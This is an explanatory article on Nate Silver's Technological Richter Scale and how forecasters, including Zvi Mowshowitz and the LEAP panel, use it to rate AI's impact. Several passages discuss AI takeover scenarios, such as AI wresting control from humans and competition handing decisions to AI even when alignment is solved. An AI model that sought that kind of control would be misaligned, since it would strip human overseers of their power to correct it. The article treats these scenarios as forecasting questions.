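# Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale and how it is used to rate AI

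## What the scale measures and how its ten levels are defined

The Technological Richter Scale (TRS) rates how much an invention changes society, from 1 to 10. Nate Silver introduced it in *On the Edge* (2024) and named it after Charles Richter's earthquake scale, which is also logarithmic. A passing thought that nobody acts on rates a 1, credit cards a 7, electricity an 8 and the printing press a 9. Artificial intelligence would rate a 10 if it displaced humans as the dominant species on Earth. Forecasters and commentators have since used the scale to say how large they expect the effect of AI to be.

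Silver played online poker for a living before he founded FiveThirtyEight, a site best known for its election forecasts, and he now writes the newsletter Silver Bulletin. His book *On the Edge* is about people who take risks analytically, from poker players to venture capitalists. He calls this loose community "the river", as he explained in *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024). The scale appears about 80% of the way through the book, according to *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (September 2024), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the defining passage at length.

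### The ten levels

Silver describes the bottom half of the scale briefly and goes into more detail at level 6, where inventions begin to affect people outside their own field. The past inventions he uses to illustrate a level are its anchors.

| Level | What the invention has to do | Silver's anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exist as an unformed idea | A stray thought in the shower |
| 2 | Work for its inventor, who keeps it private | A slightly better way to brine a chicken, known to one family |
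| 3 | Enter an official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | Find a buyer | A product on sale, or an idea whose rights somebody buys |
| 5 | Succeed commercially and matter in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Disrupt its own field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | Change everyday life measurably | Credit cards (low 7s), social media (high 7s) |
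| 8 | Disrupt the whole of society | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Change the course of human history permanently | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Begin a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking control from humans, or another "technological singularity" |

In practice, the scale's examples are more useful than its definitions for rating a technology. Two people who disagree about whether something "disrupts society" can make more progress by asking whether it has changed life as much as the car did. The placement of some examples is debatable, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks credit cards should rank higher than a low 7.

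The criterion for impact also changes as the levels rise. Levels 1 to 3 depend on how far an idea has moved beyond its inventor's mind, and levels 4 and 5 depend on whether the product sells. Above level 5, sales no longer matter, so nuclear weapons, which are not a consumer product, can rank four levels above a popular tortilla chip.

Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9, though he calls them an odd case. He grants that their effect on daily life is hard to see for someone who lives under a superpower's protection. He bases the rating on expected value, because nuclear weapons were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. Expected value multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability, so an invention can earn part of its level through harm it has not yet done and may never do. A level also doesn't indicate whether an invention is good or bad, since agriculture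 and the atomic bomb are both at 9.

### What a logarithmic scale is

Each step on a logarithmic scale multiplies the quantity being measured by a fixed amount, rather than adding a fixed amount as a ruler does. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. A tenfold increase in the number raises its logarithm by one. Logarithmic scales are useful for comparing things whose effects differ enormously in size, such as the sticky note and the domestication of wheat.

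A TRS level works like a logarithm of impact:

impact = k × 10^level

Here k is a constant whose value raters don't need, because it cancels out when they compare two inventions. An invention d levels above another has 10^d times its impact, so an 8 has a hundred times the impact of a 6, and a 10 has ten thousand times the impact of a 6.

Decimals follow the same formula, so half a level is a factor of about 3.2. The VCR, at 6.85, has about seven times the impact of the Post-it note at 6.0, although Silver calls both of them 6s. If credit cards are a 7.1, they have less than twice the impact of the VCR. Impact increases by about a quarter from 6.9 to 7.0 but nearly eightfold from 7.0 to 7.9, so the whole-number boundaries are only conveniences.

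### What Silver takes from earthquakes

Silver borrows two properties. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it, and each is about ten times as rare.

A magnitude 7 earthquake produces ten times the measured ground motion of a magnitude 6 and releases about 32 times the energy, according to *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, a reference page of the United States Geological Survey. Michigan Tech's *How Do We Measure Earthquake Magnitude?* gives the same two figures for a magnitude 5 compared with a magnitude 4. Silver mistakenly applies the tenfold figure to energy. He describes Richter's scale as a measure of the energy that earthquakes release and writes that a magnitude 7 is ten times more powerful than a magnitude 6.

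The two numbers come from two different ways of sizing an earthquake. Richter, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology, worked in 1935 from the largest wave that a particular type of seismograph recorded. He corrected it for the distance to the earthquake and took the logarithm, which makes one step of magnitude a factor of ten in the height of the wave. His method held only for Californian earthquakes within 600 kilometres of the instrument. Seismologists now prefer moment magnitude for all but small local earthquakes. They start from the seismic moment, which is the rigidity of the rock times the area of fault that slipped times the distance that it slipped, and convert it:

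moment magnitude = 2/3 × (log10(seismic moment) − 9.1)

Because the formula multiplies the logarithm of the moment by two-thirds, that logarithm has to rise by 1.5 for the magnitude to rise by 1. Each whole step in magnitude therefore multiplies the moment by 10^1.5, or about 32, and the energy released by roughly the same factor.

None of this alters a TRS rating, because Silver stipulates a factor of ten per level. But someone who applied the earthquake energy figure to technology would wrongly put a 10 a thousand times above an 8 instead of a hundred.

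The second property, the rarity of large events, holds for real earthquakes. *Magnitude and Intensity*, a textbook chapter from Minnesota State, reports seven earthquakes of magnitude 7 or greater in 2017, compared with millions of tiny ones.

If each level is ten times as powerful and ten times as rare as the one below, every level contributes the same total over a long enough stretch of history, since one 10, ten 9s and a hundred 8s add up to the same amount. On Silver's numbers, then, the many lesser inventions matter as much in total as the few famous ones. Earthquake energy, by contrast, grows 32-fold per step while the number of earthquakes falls only about tenfold, so the rare, very large ones account for most of the energy. USGS notes that the frequent small and moderate earthquakes release far less energy than a single great one. If inventions followed this pattern, the lesser ones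 would hardly matter in total.

The TRS also resembles the earthquake scale less closely than its name suggests. An earthquake has one magnitude, calculated from instrument readings, and many intensities, one for each place it shook. Seismologists traditionally worked out intensities from the damage and from what people reported feeling. A TRS rating is a single number for the whole world, like a magnitude, but the evidence behind it is more like the evidence for intensity. Silver partly concedes this when he remarks that someone in Ukraine might feel differently about nuclear weapons from someone in a country that has them.

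### How rare each level should be

Silver ties the rarity property to the calendar at level 6, whose inventions make the short list for technology of the year. If that means about one a year, and each higher level is ten times as rare, the rule is:

rate per year = 10^(6 − level)

| Level | Expected rate per year | One every | Label | Impact, with a 6 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | year | Technology of the year | 1 |
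| 7 | 0.1 | 10 years | Technology of the decade | 10 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 100 years | Technology of the century | 100 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 1,000 years | Technology of the millennium | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years | Technology of the epoch | 10,000 |

Silver's definitions mention the year, the decade and the century. The labels "millennium" and "epoch" for levels 9 and 10 appear in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and other forecasters that uses his scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, pairs credit cards with the decade, electricity with the century, agriculture with the millennium and the rise of humans with the epoch.

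The rule also applies to decimals. A 7.5 should come along about once in 32 years, or roughly once a generation, and an 8.5 about once in 316 years. Raters can use these frequencies as a second check on a score. Anyone who rates a new product 8.5 is claiming that technologies that important appear, on average, only about once every three centuries.

This is only a rule of thumb. A short list usually has several names on it, and if three inventions a year deserve a 6, every interval in the table shrinks to a third of its length. The rule fails at the bottom of the scale, where it implies that eight billion people have only 100,000 level 1 ideas, or shower thoughts, a year, which is far too few. It is useful from about level 6 upward, though people dispute whether the history of technology fits it even there.

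### Where the Industrial Revolution belongs

People who use the scale often cite the Industrial Revolution as a 9. The LEAP report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives it and the printing press as examples of a "technology of the millennium". Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay on how far AI might change the world, lists it, agriculture and the atomic bomb as things a 10 would surpass.

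Silver's definitions of the levels do not mention the Industrial Revolution. Later users of the scale assigned it a level. Their placement is a reasonable extension of his scheme, since the Industrial Revolution plainly changed the course of history for everyone after it, but a rater should not cite it as Silver's own reference point.

The Industrial Revolution differs from other level 9 entries, such as the printing press, because it was a long series of inventions in steam, textiles, iron and much else, together with the factories and cities that grew up around them. Ten 8s add up to one 9 on the scale, so a group of technologies can reach level 9 even if none of them passes level 8 alone. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution is therefore fair only if "AI" also means a group of technologies, including the robots, drugs and business methods that come out of it.

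### What makes something a 10

The comparison with earthquakes is of little help at the top of the scale. The USGS calculates that the combined energy of all earthquakes in the past 110 years or so would equal that of a single earthquake of about magnitude 9.95. A magnitude 10 earthquake would need a fault about 14,000 kilometres long.

Silver defines a level 10 technology as one that begins a new epoch and alters the fate of both humanity and the planet. He explains this through the Holocene, the geological epoch that covers roughly the past twelve thousand years. Geologists date its start by the warming at the end of the last ice age, but Silver treats it as the time in which people became the dominant species and began to reshape the Earth with their tools. Twelve thousand years is close to the ten thousand that the rarity rule predicts for a 10, a difference of less than a tenth of a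 level. Over the same period, the rule predicts about twelve 9s, slightly more than the "one or two hands" on which Silver thinks one can count them.

This reading of the Holocene puts an AI takeover at level 10. If human dominance defines the present epoch, AI "wresting control" from humans would end the epoch by definition, whether or not AI had done ten times as much as agriculture. Levels 6 to 9 are largely matters of degree, while Silver's main example of a 10 depends only on who is in charge.

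He leaves other routes to a 10 open under the name "technological singularity", a term that the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil popularized for a point at which technological change becomes too fast and too deep for people to foresee what follows. Later writers have given these routes more attention. Zvi holds that creating things smarter than humans would be at least a 10 even if humanity kept control and got the outcome it wanted, and he considers an 11 because the change would reach beyond the Earth. Second Thoughts defines "Richter 10.0 AI" as a combination of technologies: AI that can do almost anything people can do, at least as fast and as well, robots that come close to that standard in physical work, and new materials and manufacturing methods. In such a world, humans might lose control, or they might stay in charge and live in great comfort. Two forecasters who both predict a 10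 can therefore have quite different events in mind, and one of them may expect a good outcome.

The sources may also disagree about which event was the last 10. Silver says he does not mean the origin of *Homo sapiens* as such. LEAP's "rise of humans" could mean either the origin of the species or its later dominance, and Second Thoughts names the emergence of *Homo sapiens* as the only earlier event to reach level 10. The choice greatly affects the arithmetic. *Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, and under the rarity rule an event that happens once in 300,000 years would be about an 11.5.

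## How to rate AI on the scale

One person can rate AI a 7 and another a 10 without disagreeing, if the first is rating what chatbots have done so far and the second is rating what machines of every kind might do by 2075. A usable rating needs a definition of "AI", a period, a comparison with the scale's reference examples, and a separate judgment of whether the change is good or bad.

### The steps

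The first step is to define AI. Zvi rates generative AI, meaning the models that produce text, code and images, and the products built on them. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, also includes capable robots and new materials. Either definition is legitimate, but the broader one can reach a higher level on the scale, so a rater has to pick one and use it throughout. Citing the number of chatbot users as evidence about a robot economy, for example, mixes the two.

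The rater next chooses between impact so far and eventual impact. Impact so far covers only the change AI has caused by the day of the rating. A rating of eventual impact needs a date by which the impact is expected. A commenter on Zvi's post pointed out that some people expect transformative AI, but not this century. Such a person could sincerely rate AI a 10 eventually and an 8 by 2050.

The next step is to compare the technology with the anchors one level up and one level down. Zvi did this for blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, which Silver puts in the 7s. He polled his followers on whether blockchain mattered more than various 6s, and it lost badly. The microwave oven, which Silver rates a 6, then lost just as clearly to the 7s. Zvi kept the microwave at 6 and moved blockchain down to "at best a low 6". He also cited an estimate by the chatbot Claude that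 microwaves had already saved $4.5 trillion worth of people's time, while all cryptocurrencies together were worth about $2 trillion.

Comparing a technology with others on the scale is a good way to rate it. If it ranks clearly above the 6s and clearly below the 8s, we can rate it a 7 without measuring "impact" in the abstract. However, polls of one blogger's followers are weak evidence, and time saved is a different kind of quantity from market value.

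The last step is to judge whether AI's impact is good or bad, and this judgment should not change the rating. Lowering AI's rating from 8 to 7 because it has done harm is a mistake, since harm is impact too.

### AI's impact so far, in December 2026

The rating is for generative AI as of the start of December 2026. The reference points on either side of it are credit cards and social media, which are in the 7s, and cars, electricity and the internet, which are at 8.

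The figures on use easily meet Silver's test for level 7, a measurable effect on everyday life. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, September 2026) put OpenAI's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one person in seven worldwide. That figure shows reach more than depth, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as a programmer who works with AI all day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) gives a better idea of depth. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily.

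Level 8 requires disruption throughout society, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported Census Bureau survey figures in which a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. AI seems to have transformed a few fields and had only a small effect on many others. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. If companies today were asked the same question about electricity, far more would probably report an effect.

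Someone who favours an 8 could reply that a survey of businesses counts a two-person shop the same as a large employer, so a quarter of businesses may account for much more than a quarter of the work. Profits can also fail to reflect a real change, because competition may force businesses to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. And some of the disruption happens outside the office. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reported another weekly rise in computer outages and other cyber incidents in mid-November. Those explaining the incidents mostly denied an attack and blamed either AI for overloading systems or hurried security patches for crashing them.

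AI is also hard to compare with Silver's level 8 examples because they have had decades to spread, while ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. A young technology will nearly always score below its eventual level, though that is no reason to raise a rating of its impact so far.

On these figures, 7.7 is a reasonable rating. It puts AI well above credit cards and close to social media, with about half the impact of the internet. A rater could use the same evidence to defend anything from about 7.4 to 8.0, which is a fourfold difference in impact.

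The direction so far is mixed. In ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, Silver said his impression was that AI makes the best people more productive and may make weaker ones worse at their work. He also mentioned users whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe they had discovered a new law of physics. The complete rating for generative AI's impact so far, as of December 2026, is about 7.7 with a mixed direction.

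### From impact so far to eventual impact

Because the scale is logarithmic, a rater who has both numbers can work out how much of the total change has already happened:

share of eventual impact so far = 10^(level so far − eventual level)

With 7.7 as the level so far, the forecasts that people make for AI imply very different amounts of change still to come.

| Eventual level | Eventual impact compared with today's | Share that has already happened |
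|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2 times | 50% |
| 8.5 | 6 times | 16% |
| 9.0 | 20 times | 5% |
| 10.0 | 200 times | 0.5% |

Somebody who expects AI to rate an 8.0 thinks the world has already seen half of what it will do, while somebody who expects a 10 thinks almost nothing has happened yet. Disappointing profit figures from 2026 will therefore hardly change the second person's rating.

Silver rated AI in "It's time to come to grips with AI", a newsletter post that *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review* dates to 27 January 2025. He rated even a bearish case a high 7 or a low 8, and he thought that an outcome like the Industrial Revolution might be the default. Other users of the scale place the Industrial Revolution at 9, which would make that default at least ten times as large as his bearish case.

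Zvi had set his floor slightly higher in September 2024. In his pessimistic scenario, which he calls "only internet big", progress would stop at about the level of a GPT-5, one generation beyond the best models of the time. Even in that scenario, he thought an 8.0 was "baked in", because costs would fall at least another tenfold, developers would write better software around the models, and people would gradually build them into their work and lives. His estimate rose to about 8.5 when he added the improvements he was very confident of. When he asked his followers how advanced models would have to become to reach a solid 8, only 45% agreed that GPT-5-level models would be enough.

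Silver's reasoning changes above 8.5. He holds that any substantial advance beyond GPT-5-level models would put AI at least in the 9s. AI that good would probably be superintelligent or able to help people build a superintelligence, and either would make it a 10. He takes seriously one objection, that AI may be near the top of an S-curve, where fast growth levels off. Training data could run short, or each improvement could require far more resources than the last.

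AI progress continued past the point where his pessimistic scenario had it stopping. By November 2026 he was writing about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Version numbers don't measure capability, so this alone doesn't show that AI has made the substantial advance he had in mind. But in *AI #195* Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AI that could do all remote work, might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they also might not.

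Newman also arrives at a 10, but with a different argument and a longer timeline. Second Thoughts is usually sceptical about AI's near-term effects, and Newman still discounts claims that AI will transform the world in the next few years. But he sees a strong case that within 50 years people will build "Richter 10.0 AI", whose three pillars are AI, robots and new materials.

Newman's argument depends on a threshold. A virus that infects 0.9 new people per victim dies out, while one that infects 1.1 can sweep through a population, so a small difference in the rate can completely change the result. Newman thinks the threshold for AI is adaptability. When earlier machines took over a job, people moved to work that no machine could do yet. If AI can learn the new work faster than people can retrain, people will no longer have that option.

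He gives two main reasons to think the threshold is within reach. The first is that annual spending on AI is, by his estimate, about 15 times the peak for the Apollo programme. The second is AI's progress over the past half-century. In 1975 the most advanced AI systems were rule-based programs that showed some skill at medical diagnosis but were never used in practice. By 2025 AI was beating elite human competitors in mathematics and coding contests. He finds it hard to believe that another 50 years of such progress would not be enough to reach the threshold.

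To show how such AI could get around regulation and other things that slow change, Newman imagines 10,000 robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and building copies of themselves. If their number doubles every year, there are about 10 million by 2065. If it then doubles every six months, there are about 10 trillion by 2075. The arithmetic is correct, but the scenario assumes the hardest part, a robot industry that can reproduce itself without help from Earth. Newman presents it as an illustration and expects reality to be messier.

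He also appeals to economic history, which is weaker support. He describes world output as growing at an ever faster percentage rate, but one of his readers replied that the line since 1950 is roughly straight on a logarithmic chart, which means the growth rate has been steady. Growth at a steady rate would still make the world very rich eventually, but it gives no particular reason to expect a break from the trend in the next few decades.

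### Adding direction to the level

A chart in Silver's book combines the two questions. For each level from 7 to 10, he divides the possible outcomes of AI by how good or bad they would be for people, with the best on the left. A line marks the threshold AI has already passed. At level 10, he splits the outcomes evenly between good and bad, and he expects them to be either very good or very bad, with little in between.

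Zvi agrees with that last point but thinks several of Silver's splits are too pessimistic at the lower levels. If AI stays at 7, he sees at least a 90% chance that the result is substantially good or better. At 8, he gives at least 70% to the best category on the chart, and his one worry is that AI might enable a destructive technology that nobody can defend against. He thinks Silver's split at 9 is reasonable, though he has trouble imagining how AI would reach that level and stop there.

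At 10, Zvi thinks the odds are worse than even, mainly because of competition. Once AI makes better decisions than people do, any person, company or country that refuses to let it decide will lose to those that let it, and control will gradually pass to the AI. This could happen even if developers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers want, because the pressure comes from the users. Zvi admits that much of his remaining hope is that he has misunderstood something important.

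Zvi therefore disagrees with Silver about how quickly the danger increases from one level to the next. He puts the chance of a good outcome at 90% at level 7 and less than 50% at level 10, so he sees the level as the best available predictor of whether the outcome will be good or bad. Someone who shares this view should find forecasts of a high level alarming even when they come from enthusiasts.

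In 2025 Silver drew a simpler two-by-two grid, with AI's importance on one axis and whether its effects are good or bad on the other. The grid loses the detail of the four levels but separates people whom public debate tends to lump together. For example, one critic may think AI is an overrated product that fills the internet with rubbish, while another fears it will take over the world. Both are against AI, but the grid puts them in different boxes. Evidence that AI is becoming more capable would weaken the first critic's case and strengthen the second's.

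### A safe 10, or only an 8?

Zvi finds the scale most useful when he talks to optimists. When someone says AI will turn out fine, he wants to know whether they expect a 10 that humanity survives or only an 8. In his experience most mean an 8, and he wishes they would say so, because the two positions rest on entirely different arguments.

People who rate AI "only an 8" argue that its abilities will be limited because progress is flattening out, models cannot go beyond their training data, models are too unreliable for important work, or intelligence achieves little without a body. Zvi rejects the last argument because an AI could pay people to act for it. People who expect a safe 10 accept that AI will have enormous abilities. They argue that humans will be safe because alignment is easy enough, a single benevolent power will keep order, or keeping humans comfortable would take so little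 of a superintelligence's resources that it would do it anyway. Zvi considers some of the arguments about alignment fairly good, but he thinks most people who make them ignore the competition that would follow once alignment is solved.

People can be equally optimistic about AI overall while making very different forecasts. In an invented example, Ann gives an 80% chance to level 8, where she thinks a good outcome is 95% likely, and a 20% chance to level 10, where she thinks it is 25% likely. Her overall chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 81%. Ben is certain that AI will reach level 10 and also gives it an 81% chance of going well. If a new model convinced Ann that AI was certain to reach level 10, her estimate would fall to 25%, while Ben's would stay at 81%.

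The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a developed version of the "only an 8" position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to be one too. Silver uses both as examples of level 8, so a "normal" technology can still have a very large impact. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Zvi would share much of their calm if he agreed that AI is only an 8, so the useful argument to have with them is about AI's capabilities.

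### How Silver's own view has changed

Silver's ratings from January 2025 are his clearest, and he has since talked about AI mostly without the scale. In February and March 2025 he wrote a new preface for the paperback of *On the Edge*, which says that his P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, had gone up since the book. At the time, Elon Musk had great influence in the White House and the government was pushing AI forward faster.

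By that summer he was less impressed with AI. In *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler episode that he and the economist Tyler Cowen recorded in July, he put the past year's progress at the 40th percentile of his expectations, slightly slower than his middle guess. He had become less convinced that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. He saw a big gap between AI that can roughly do desk jobs and AI that is superintelligent or can do physical work. He kept to his earlier forecast that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Cowen expected one to two.

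Cowen teased Silver for thinking that AI could not be a superforecaster but "can do us all in". Silver answered that he worried about people using AI to make weapons or dangerous chemicals. Cowen objected that those would be bad events, not doom. His point is fair in terms of the scale, because an AI that helps terrorists could be a harmful 7 or 8, and a rater who fears that outcome doesn't have to predict a 10.

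In the same year, Silver gave ChinaTalk rough odds on AI's impact. He saw a 25% chance that AI "just blows our socks off" fairly soon, and another 25% chance that it does so over one to three decades. In the remaining 50%, AI is more important than the internet or the car but does not fundamentally reshape human dynamics across a broad range of fields. He did not name a level on the scale, but the internet and the car are his examples of an 8, so even the more modest half of his forecast placed AI above them.

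His tone has since become more urgent. Early in 2026 he published "The singularity won't be gentle", a title that echoes "The Gentle Singularity", an optimistic 2025 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. "AI is moving way too fast" followed in November. Silver (2026) introduced that article to his followers by calling the situation "increasingly unhinged". He thought it insane that the leading labs were racing to build "recursive superintelligence" without a plan they were confident would control it. "Recursive" refers to AI that builds better AI, the process he had doubted sixteen months earlier. He could fear the race without being sure that anyone will finish it, so these remarks are better evidence of how he now sees AI's direction than of what level he expects it to reach on the scale.

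## How to forecast AI's level with probabilities

A forecaster who says AI will be an 8 by 2040 has left out how sure they are. One person might say this because they are nearly certain of an 8, while another might think a 7 and a 9 equally likely and quote the average. A 9 has a hundred times the impact of a 7, so the second person expects, on average, about five times as much impact as the first.

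Spreading 100% over the levels removes the ambiguity. An easy way is to estimate the chance that AI reaches at least level 8, at least level 9, and level 10, then subtract to get the chance of each level. Someone who answers 80%, 40% and 10% gives 20% to level 7 or below, 40% to level 8, 30% to level 9 and 10% to level 10. AI's impact so far sets a rough floor, because societies seldom undo changes of this size. If AI is already at about 7.7, a forecast for 2040 should give level 6 very little probability.

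### How LEAP asked the question

LEAP has collected forecasts in this form twice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one survey over the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament, and 1,400 members of the American public.

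Roughly 7% of the about 4,000 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's lists completed a survey. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI safety, compared with 14% of the people first invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those first invited. The team weighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that its main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how excited a person already was about AI.

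The panellists gave the probability that AI would reach each of six "levels of net impact on human society" by the end of 2040. They saw shortened versions of Silver's descriptions, with a few changes. Level 5 became the "technology of the month", the Industrial Revolution was added to the examples of a 9, and the rise of humans replaced an AI takeover as the example of a 10.

The word "net" is a flaw in the question. Harm counts as impact on Silver's scale, but a panellist could take "net" to mean benefits minus harms, and so give a low level to an AI that caused enormous amounts of both.

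The institute told panellists that it would not resolve the question, because it is inherently subjective, so the answers will never be scored. It offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written reasons. It plans to settle a different question, about the speed of AI progress, by polling the panel in December 2030. A poll would work for the Richter scale too, but forecasters would then be predicting their colleagues' votes rather than what will happen in the world, and the two are easy to confuse. The institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error in how it had reported a question of this kind.

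### What the panel answered

LEAP first asked the question in the summer of 2025 and repeated it between 20 April and 11 May 2026. These are the average probabilities from everyone who answered each time:

| Group | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |

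In 2025, experts put 63% on level 8 or above, while the public put 43% there. The experts also put 16% on level 6 or below, which looks too high given how many people use AI now. In 2026, the experts put 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, while the superforecasters put 23% and 8.5% on them.

Some of the change between the two surveys could come from different people answering. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. It calculated each group's mean level:

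| Group (same people both times) | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Equivalent change in impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | 1.6 times |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 2.5 times |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | 1.2 times |

The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts. In 2025, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) chose level 7 as the most likely, but by 2026 the largest group (43%) chose level 8. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%.

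Individual forecasts moved much more than the averages. Over nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a whole level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. Each level is a tenfold step, so these are large changes, and they suggest that many people aren't firmly committed to their forecasts.

An average also hides disagreement. The experts' average of 11% for level 10 could mean that every expert thinks it unlikely, or that a few think it likely and the rest give it almost no chance. On the LEAP questions where Murphy and colleagues could separate disagreement between experts from individual experts' uncertainty, each made up about half of the total variation.

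Another question in the 2026 survey helps check whether the experts' answers are consistent. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all the work in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Together, these imply about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039. But the experts put 35% on level 9 or 10 by 2040. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians with averages, but it suggests the experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture without first matching the best professionals. Zvi, by contrast, had trouble imagining an AI that reaches level 9 and stops there.

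The next wave of LEAP, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy instead of repeating the Richter question.

### The panellists' reasons

In 2025 the panellists also explained their answers in writing. Those who favoured high levels mostly argued that AI differs in kind from earlier inventions because it adds to human intelligence, may come to exceed it, and can help build its successors, which could accelerate progress. Many thought AI had already reached level 7. Some made a case for level 8, citing its effects on geopolitics, energy planning, education and biomedical research. If they are right, even slow progress would be enough for an 8 by 2040. One panellist argued for level 9 because AI could replace human labour in most fields and so force societies to adopt a new economic model, much as the Industrial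 Revolution helped bring in capitalism.

Panellists who favoured low levels talked most about bottlenecks. One gave the example of shipping, where a hold-up in the Suez or Panama Canal costs more as world trade grows. Similarly, when AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the overall gain. If clinical trials made up a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug, and AI could do everything else instantly, drug development would be ten times faster. A more capable AI could not speed it up further if the trials still took as long as before.

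Other low forecasts relied on the slow spread of earlier inventions. One panellist estimated that computers took about 25 years to change things, and that the internet took 15 years to produce the web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. Twenty-five to thirty years from ChatGPT's release would be roughly 2047 to 2052, well after LEAP's cut-off.

Most panellists with low forecasts also questioned whether AI would bring enough tangible benefits to transform the economy. One doubted that AI would give the average citizen much to buy beyond things like better games and cheaper goods. A lack of things to buy is weak evidence for a low rating on this scale, because sales stop mattering above level 5.

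### Expected impact

Probabilities for the levels can be turned into an expected impact, if we take the tenfold steps at face value. Counting the impact of a level 8 technology as 1, the formula is:

expected impact = sum of (probability × 10^(level − 8))

With the experts' full-sample probabilities from 2026, and everything below level 8 counted as a 7, the sum is:

| Level | Probability | Impact, with an 8 as 1 | Contribution | Share of total |
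|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.40 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11.00 | 80% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.8 | 100% |

The experts' forecasts imply an expected impact of about 13.8 times that of electricity or the car, which are at level 8. The base-10 logarithm of 13.8 is 1.14, so this impact corresponds to level 9.1. About 80% of the expected impact comes from the 11% chance that AI reaches level 10.

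That is a full level above the mean of about 8, because expected impact gives more weight to the top of the scale. Moving from 9 to 10 adds a hundred times as much impact as moving from 7 to 8, but a mean of levels counts the two moves equally. The mean level describes a middling outcome, and expected impact is more useful to anyone who has to prepare for the extremes.

Expected impact is also much more sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Each percentage point on level 10 adds as much to the total as a guaranteed 8, and few people can tell an 11% chance from an 8% one. Using whole-number levels matters too, because if the panellists who worry about a 10 have a 10.5 in mind, the contribution from level 10 more than triples. Anyone who quotes the 13.8 should therefore include the probabilities used to calculate it.

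### Keeping good and bad outcomes apart

An expected impact of 13.8 includes harms as well as benefits. Silver splits the outcomes at level 10 evenly between good and bad. If we apply his split to the experts' 11%, half of the 11 units in the table come from futures that are very good for people and half from futures that are very bad. Adding the two halves counts a catastrophe the same as a golden age, while subtracting one from the other gives zero, as if level 10 could be ignored. A more useful forecast lists them separately, as a 5.5% chance of a good 10 and a 5.5% chance of a bad one.

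LEAP did not ask whether AI's effect would be positive or negative at each level. In the 2026 survey it asked separately about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, which 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected to be somewhat or very positive. These are shares of people, so they can't be multiplied by the probabilities for the levels.

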